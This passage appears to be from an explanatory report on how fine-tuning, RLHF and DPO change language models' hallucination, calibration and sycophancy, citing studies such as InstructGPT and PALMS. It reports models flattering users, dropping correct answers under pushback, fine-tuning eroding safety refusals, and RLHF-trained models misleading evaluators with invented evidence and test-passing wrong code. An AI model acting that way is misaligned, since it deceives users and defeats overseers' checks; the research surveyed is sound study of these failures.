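A model may also fail to apply information that is plainly in its prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to use a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the person needs the car there. In a set of 500 everyday questions with similar traps, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

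Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that were common in the pretraining text. In simplified form, their result is

P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (π₁ / π₂) × (c₁ / c₂)

The sign ≳ means "approximately at least". The first ratio compares how common the association between short distances and walking (π₁) was in pretraining with how common the one between car washes and cars (π₂) was. The second ratio compares how strongly each association leads to its answer. If the first association was ten times as common and the two are equally strong, the model will be at least about ten times as likely to recommend walking as driving.

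The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not favour either association. This does not always hold, since Canedo's results show that instructions can change answers drastically. The formula therefore describes what happens when the model fails to use a condition, but it cannot predict how often that will happen. The error rates come from questions designed to mislead, so they are probably higher than in ordinary use. Still, the pharmacy should not assume that the assistant will follow a rule just because the rule is in its prompt.

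### What 80 written answers changed in GPT-3

Training a model on even a small set of approved answers can change its behaviour. In a well-known early demonstration, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) worked with GPT-3 at OpenAI. They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. On health, for example, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment.

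They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and 10 on topics where the model had done badly. A professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Training went through the set twice. For the largest model, it used four examples at a time and so adjusted the weights only 40 times.

To test the result, the researchers wrote five new questions on each topic and had each model answer every question three times. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen position, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the average ratings for the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

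| Topic | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended changes in diet and disparaged doctors' knowledge of nutrition. The fine-tuned model told the user to see a doctor and listed the standard treatments. Toxicity-detection software also rated the fine-tuned models' text as less toxic. The largest fine-tuned model scored within 3% of the original on 18 tests of general ability, such as arithmetic and anagrams, and within 1% on 12 of them.

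The ratings measure agreement with positions the researchers had chosen, not truth or safety. In one typical answer, the fine-tuned model correctly told a child who described sexual abuse that this was grooming, but added that the child should be grateful for having a choice about what to do. The fine-tuned models also made new associations. The word the largest one used most often to describe Muslims was "heterosexual".

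The researchers trained other copies of GPT-3 on 100 passages of ordinary good writing, mostly encyclopedic or journalistic. The toxicity of these control models fell less, which suggests that good prose alone does not explain the improvement. But the control passages were not questions and answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the chosen positions and how much from learning to answer questions calmly.

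In preliminary experiments, most measures of the answers levelled off at about 60 examples. These measures covered punctuation, length and whether the model answered the question, so 60 is an estimate of how many examples it takes to teach a form of answer, and is little guide to how many it takes to teach good judgement. GPT-3 was also a base model. Developers today usually start with a model that has already had extensive training of this kind, so another 80 examples would help it less. Harder skills may need more examples. Ye and colleagues, for instance, used about 4,500 questions to train models to cite their sources.

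Solaiman and Dennison wondered whether putting all their examples in the input would work as well as training on them, but GPT-3's input limit was too small to test this. Eighty answers of at most 340 words total no more than about 27,000 words, which would fit in the input of many current models. The pharmacy could try putting its examples in the input first, and fine-tune only if that works poorly or makes each answer too expensive.

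### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can increase hallucination if the approved answers contain facts that the model does not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models hallucinated more as they learned such facts. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding from the same year that fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later.

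Suppose the pharmacy trains its assistant on questions about its own brand of cough syrup, with answers that list the ingredients, but leaves the leaflets out of the training examples. The model has no basis for these answers, but training still rewards it for giving them, so it may learn to give specific answers about other products it knows nothing about. If each example includes the leaflet, the model can instead learn to find the ingredients in the text. Kalai and colleagues' description also suggests stopping the training early, before the hallucination rate rises.

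Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's existing protections. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that this can happen even when the training examples are harmless. Even if the pharmacy's approved answers were all polite and accurate, training on them might make the assistant more willing to tell someone how much of a medicine would be fatal. Tests of general ability like those used for GPT-3 would not reveal this, since a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still be good at arithmetic. The pharmacy would have to repeat its safety tests after every round of training.

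Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. Good examples can also have effects beyond the questions they cover. Training GPT-3 on 80 answers improved its ratings on every topic, even though 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set. Training on a few examples can therefore improve or worsen a model's responses to questions its developers never thought of, and they can find out which only by testing.

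### Cases the authors did not foresee

A person who writes instructions or examples has to imagine the situations in which the model will use them. The pharmacy's prompt covers a question that the leaflets do not answer, but not two leaflets that disagree, a leaflet the manufacturer has withdrawn, or a customer who asks about a dose for a dog. Setiawan's models failed in this way because their instructions covered missing evidence but not false evidence. A developer who asks for short answers is also probably thinking of ordinary questions, not questions with a false assumption.

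The model may still handle an unforeseen case well, as GPT-3 did with most of the new questions. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that their examples brought out similar text from the model's pretraining data. If so, the method will work less well for cultures and subjects that the pretraining text seldom covers. They tested it only in American English.

A developer can add examples when tests reveal a weakness, as Solaiman and Dennison did once, but this takes skilled work each time. They hired a professional because the first answers, written by one of them, produced poor results. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of the values in GPT-3's output, notes that the work takes labour, time and money. It also stresses that the outcome depends on the values and experience of the engineers, writers and raters. The test questions also depended on the researchers' choices.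 All 40 came from the eight topics they had chosen, so the ratings could not reveal a problem with any other topic.

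## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback change a model's answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, usually after supervised fine-tuning. Its effect on factual errors depends on what the judges can check. In the best-known early experiment, people strongly preferred the model's answers after RLHF, but the model invented content more often than it had after supervised fine-tuning alone.

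### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that experiment, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgements, after testing how well applicants recognised sensitive and harmful text. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

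The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, or answers written by the contractors. This set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors. Training made 16 passes through it. After the first pass, the model was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving, so predicting a good answer is a somewhat different skill from giving one that people like.

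Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the full set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Someone who could not write a good summary of a contract may still be able to say which of two summaries is clearer.

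### From comparisons to scores

People can't rank every answer a model writes during training, so the reward model scores answers in place of the contractors. It starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. The developers replace its last layer, which would choose the next token, with one that outputs a single number, so that the model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score.

A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

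P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The chance that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap, each answer has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these chances, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to give the demonstrations an average of zero.

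Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the contractors' choices. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the contractor's choice. If the gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 when the contractor chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when they chose the other. When 73% of contractors prefer A, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss.

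InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people whose judgements they had been trained on, and 69.6% of other people's. The models therefore predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have. But a reward model's score measures what raters prefer, so it reflects accuracy only when raters notice errors and mark answers down for them.

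### Raising the score without drifting too far

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights according to the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues did this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using 31,000 customer prompts and no human-written answers.

If training pursued the score alone, the language model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The reward model learned from ordinary answers, so its scores become less reliable as the text moves away from them. Training therefore subtracts a penalty for drift and maximises the average of

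r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer written by the model in training. π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, gives to that answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to it. β sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalized. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. The average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the trained model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models differ.

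This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for their own method:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best probability for an answer is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. There are too many possible answers to compute this sum in practice, so PPO moves towards the solution in small steps and may not reach it.

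The formula shows that RLHF reweights answers the starting model could already give, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. With β = 1, scoring one point higher than a rival multiplies an answer's odds against that rival by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a weak penalty can turn a very rare answer into the usual one.

### An obscure birthday under two ways of scoring

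Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone barely mentioned in its training text. It gives the right date 1% of the time, gives a wrong date 94% of the time, and says "I don't know" 5% of the time. Let β be 1.

First, suppose the raters can't check dates and find a specific answer more helpful, so every date scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. Multiplying the dates' combined starting probability, 0.95, by exp(1), or 2.718, gives 2.582. "I don't know" stays at 0.05, because exp(0) is 1. Dividing 0.05 by the total, 2.632, gives "I don't know" a new probability of 1.9%, down from 5%.

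If the raters know the person's birthday, they score the right date 1, abstention 0 and a wrong date −1. The three products are 0.027 for the right date, 0.050 for abstention and 0.94 × 0.368 = 0.346 for the wrong dates. Dividing each by their total of 0.423 gives the last column.

| Answer | Before training | After, if raters cannot check | After, if raters can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1.0% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
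| Wrong date | 94.0% | 97.1% | 81.8% |
| "I don't know" | 5.0% | 1.9% | 11.8% |

The same algorithm makes the model bluff less when raters are well informed and more when they aren't. Even with well-informed raters, the model still gives a wrong date four times out of five, because training penalizes it for moving away from the starting model. Always abstaining would raise the average score from −0.93 to 0 but incur a penalty of 3.0, since the starting model rarely abstained. The best compromise raises the average score to −0.75 with a penalty of only 0.11.

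### What carries over to the next birthday

These figures are the optimum for that one prompt. The right date became more likely because the raters' scores revealed it, so the model in effect learned one person's birthday, which doesn't help it give anyone else's.

The model can learn that dates for people like this usually score badly, and this lesson carries over to the next person. A rough calculation treats all dates as one answer with their average score, (0.01 − 0.94) / 0.95, or about −0.98. The table compares the two situations, assuming the new person is just as obscure and the raters can check.

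| β | Same person: right | Wrong | No answer | New person: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 81.8% | 11.8% | 0.9% | 86.8% | 12.3% |
| 0.5 | 29.4% | 50.7% | 19.9% | 0.8% | 72.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.0% | 2.8% | 8.2% | 0.3% | 27.2% | 72.5% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost memorises the first person's birthday but mostly abstains when asked about the new person, which is the more useful behaviour to learn. A developer who tested the model only on people from the training set would see only the first result and might conclude that the model can now answer questions about birthdays correctly.

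Even abstention carries over to new questions only if the model can distinguish obscure people from well-known ones. Otherwise, the same training will also make it decline to give birthdays it could have given correctly. The result therefore depends as much on how well the model can detect the limits of its knowledge as on how carefully the raters check.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF with PPO is cumbersome because the developer has to train a separate reward model and have the language model generate new answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same optimum without either step.

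It works by reading the solution backwards. If the best model is the starting model reweighted by the scores, then the scores can be recovered from the two models' probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is the hard part to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. The loss for a pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B becomes

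loss = −log σ(β × log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − β × log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)))

where σ converts a gap in scores into a probability, so that σ(1) is 73%. The language model serves as its own reward model. Its score for an answer is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training started.

At the start of training, no answer's probability has changed, so the gap is 0 and the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with β = 1, the gap is log 4 and the predicted chance that people prefer A is 80%. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order change its weights more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

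In the birthday example, raters who cannot check dates prefer a date to "I don't know" 73% of the time. With enough such comparisons, DPO would multiply the odds of giving a date rather than abstaining by 2.7, which gives the same 1.9% as before. Changing the algorithm therefore doesn't help with errors that the raters missed.

DPO did at least as well as PPO in tests on summarising, dialogue and controlling the tone of a text, with models of up to 6 billion weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. In practice the two methods can still give different results. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO keeps collecting scores on the model's current answers.

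### What people preferred about InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's input included worked examples. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

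InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning, so the gain did not come from the demonstrations alone. The extra training also took little compute. It used about 1.6% as much as GPT-3's pretraining by Ouyang and colleagues' figures, and 0.31% by Davidson and colleagues' estimate.

PPO training made the model worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty for drift worked less well, because it lowered the scores from the reward model and never fully restored reading comprehension.

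### Invented content before and after reinforcement learning

In tasks such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, the contractors also marked answers that contained unsupported claims, meaning information that was not in the input. These claims appeared in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

The comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT covers two stages of training, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and then reinforcement learning. The model with only supervised fine-tuning invented content less often than InstructGPT, so the demonstrations account for the improvement over GPT-3, and reinforcement learning reversed part of it. People still preferred InstructGPT's answers overall.

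The instructions to contractors may be part of the reason. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on judgements that favour helpfulness may well give a high score to a fuller summary with an invented detail. The evidence on this point is limited, since tasks with a supplied text made up less than a tenth of the prompts, and the published rates combine models of different sizes.

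Results on questions that need no supplied text were better. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the set built around common misconceptions. The results section describes the improvement as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently.

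Two other habits of InstructGPT may come from its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and only then mentioned that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because few training prompts contained a false assumption. InstructGPT also hedged when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, replying that nobody could predict this accurately. The contractors had instructions to reward humility, so the reward model may have learned to favour hedging even when the answer is obvious.

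All these models are several generations old, so the figures for invented content should not be applied to current ones. More recent work supports the gain on misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues cite findings that RLHF, DPO and training on AI feedback reduce some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters are much more likely to recognise a popular myth than a wrong birthday.

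### Toxic text from InstructGPT

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the openings of texts, many of them already offensive, and had software and contractors rate the continuations. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

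Human feedback made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. This was partly deliberate, because the developers did not train the model to refuse harmful requests in this project. They also found no improvement on two tests of social bias.

Here too, the model with only supervised fine-tuning was rated the least toxic of those compared. But the contractors liked its continuations least and found that they fitted the opening text poorly. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been writing very short or broken text, in which case its low toxicity is weak evidence about the effect of its training.

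### How GPT-4 lost calibration

GPT-4 is the best-known case of RLHF damaging calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base model and the version trained on human feedback were equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and after reinforcement learning they matched it much less closely.

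Reinforcement learning from human feedback can worsen a model's calibration without changing its accuracy. Suppose a base model answers 1,000 questions with two options each. It gives its favourite option a probability of 60% every time and is right on 600 questions, so it is perfectly calibrated. If raters like firm answers, the reward model may score the favourite one point higher than the other option. With β = 1, the favourite's probability rises to 80%. The model still favours the same options and gets 600 right, but it is now overconfident by 20 percentage points.

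Pretraining would correct this overconfidence, because lowering the confidence from 80% to 60% would cut the average prediction loss from 0.78 to 0.67. RLHF does not reward that correction. Its penalty for drift limits how far the probabilities move from the starting model's, but doesn't measure their accuracy.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this explanation on open questions, where a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. They had each model answer every question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. Across more than 650 experiments, with models of up to 72 billion weights, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many models with further training were not, and most of those were overconfident.

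The clearest evidence comes from three versions of the small model Mistral-7B. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had DPO was much worse. This fits the explanation, because supervised fine-tuning, unlike DPO, uses the same prediction loss as pretraining. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared, and proposed another round of fine-tuning to restore calibration.

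Factors other than human feedback may also worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning before answering did so on maths problems, even in base models. The models were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts gave a different one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the loss to the conversational format, because models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user. It also mentions sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user.

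Not every model loses calibration in post-training. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions were better calibrated and better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, at every size and on all three measures of confidence. Differences in how studies measure confidence and how developers train their models may explain some of the disagreement with GPT-4's result. That result is therefore a reason to test a model's calibration after training, but not to assume it will have worsened.

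The loss matters to a developer who uses confidence to decide when the system should abstain. Suppose the system answers only when its confidence is at least 80%. In the two-option example, every answer would pass after the change, although 40% are wrong. The developer can avoid this by measuring how often answers at each confidence level are right and setting the threshold from those results.

### AI feedback and automatic checks

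Developers now combine human comparisons with other sources of reward, such as a language model that compares answers in place of a person. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early form in which people write the criteria and a model uses them to judge, for example, which answer is less harmful. Training on a list of written principles works this way.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* also describes alignment techniques that train more powerful models with data derived from smaller models, and credits them with more natural conversation and a better understanding of nuance. These are improvements in style, which Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* affects both what a model can do and how useful people find it. Lambert therefore objects to the common charge that RLHF is "just style transfer".

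AI feedback can cover more answers than people have time to read, but an AI judge can miss the same errors as human raters. For example, if it doesn't know a person's birthday, it may also prefer a confident date to an honest "I don't know". A judge that can search for the date can do better if it finds the right page.

The other source is a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing the result of a maths problem with a stored solution or running code against a set of tests. *Lecture 1*, from Lambert's course on RLHF, lists three parts of post-training: instruction tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for tasks that a program can check. A developer can use all three on one model, with checked rewards for mathematics and preferences for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

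The same formula applies when a program checks the answers and assigns the reward. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then with β = 1 the optimal model solves it 54% of the time. Because the program checks only the result, a fluent but wrong solution can't mislead a rater, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument.

How the program scores an abstention also matters. If it scores the right birthday 1 and everything else 0, the model in the earlier example gives the right date 2.7% of the time after training, gives a wrong one 92.4% of the time and says "I don't know" 4.9% of the time. The right date becomes more likely, but wrong dates are still 19 times as common as abstentions, exactly as before training. To change that ratio, the developer has to score a wrong date below "I don't know".

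## Why does human feedback leave some factual errors and add others?

Human feedback leaves factual errors in place when raters miss them, and it adds new ones when raters prefer an answer for some reason other than its truth, such as its agreement with the user or its persuasiveness. The reward model learns these preferences along with the better ones, and training makes such answers more common. A developer can do without raters by rewarding only correct final answers, but that leaves the model's reasoning unchecked.

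### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in five assistants trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

In one test, assistants commented on a poem, an argument or a maths solution. They were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user disliked it. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. Accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

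The researchers also challenged answers by replying that they didn't think the answer was right and asking if the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India.

The last test used 15 famous poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked. When a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath and asked for an analysis, the assistant might discuss the poem as Plath's. The assistant had the right answer in its weights but did not use it, so teaching it more about poetry would not have helped.

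Changing an answer when a user objects is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model that is right 60% of the time disagrees with a user who is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the model is right in only 27% of these disagreements and should change its answer. A model that is right 95% of the time would be right in 83% of its disagreements with the same user and should keep its answer.

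Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that when a user objected and named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firm answers as often as uncertain ones. A sensible model would give up the uncertain ones more readily. The study covered 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to finished releases. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did so to some extent. Those versions included some at the supervised fine-tuning stage, so training on preferences is unlikely to be the only cause.

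Such tests measure a model's behavior. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and object that none of this research evaluates human perception. A user might see a changed answer as flattery, politeness or a fair response to new information. This criticism matters less when the model replaces a correct fact with a false one, because the answer is then wrong however the user sees it.

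### What raters and reward models prefer

To find out whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from these labels:

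P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much that feature matters, and σ converts the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights.

Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify a small bias. Suppose agreement raises that chance from 50% to 56%. A reward model that learns this will score an agreeable answer 0.24 higher than an equally good answer that disagrees. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, optimal training then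 multiplies the ratio of the agreeable answer's probability to the other's by 11.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. They compared answers that corrected the user with sycophantic answers, which argued for the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred explained corrections overall, though less reliably for harder misconceptions.

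This test made the choice unusually difficult. The researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The crowd workers also could not look anything up. However, they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who holds one may be even more pleased to see it confirmed.

Using such a reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy. Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users and repeat their mistakes as its reinforcement learning progressed. But when the researchers used the reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. Human preferences are therefore one of several causes of sycophancy, and their effect depends on what else the reward model rewards.

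### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

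The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Adding a reward can reverse a model's preference even if the main signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, it trails by 0.2 points.

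Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and the user trial could not reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

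OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier model the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release. The explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of users' ratings from that of the other changes. Users' ratings also differ from the judgements of paid raters, who usually follow instructions and have no personal stake in the conversation.

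### Wrong answers that persuade

Even a rater who doesn't want to be flattered can accept a wrong answer if it is argued convincingly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such answers more common, using reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from APPS.

For each reading question, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes per question to judge the answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes per problem to judge programs written by another small model, and could run them and write their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions, some produced before reinforcement learning and some after, without knowing which were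 which.

The reading experiment used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because in a trial run the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

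| Task | Change in approval | False positives before | After | All misjudgements before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained on human feedback, people approved more of its answers, but hardly more of them were correct. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance. Evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's answers, since the readers used the full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

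The trained models' errors were harder to spot. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and they contained more convincing invented evidence or selective quotes from the passage. The programs written after training were less readable, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the version written before training.

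However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the experiment. They examined the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens during training. According to GPT-4o, this left too little text to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received no part of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the text.

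Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and the full stories. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not by itself explain the original decline.

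Wen and colleagues defended the design by saying that real raters also work with limited information. This is true of some rating work, but a developer would not normally withhold most of a story from the model that has to answer questions about it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. Their results do not establish how often ordinary RLHF makes errors more persuasive. The original experiment still shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to find the right answer.

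### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can also have faults that none of its raters share, especially when it scores answers unlike those it was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward.

Measuring this would normally take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They used it to label which answer was better in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained language models on the smaller models' scores, and used the large model to measure whether the answers had really improved.

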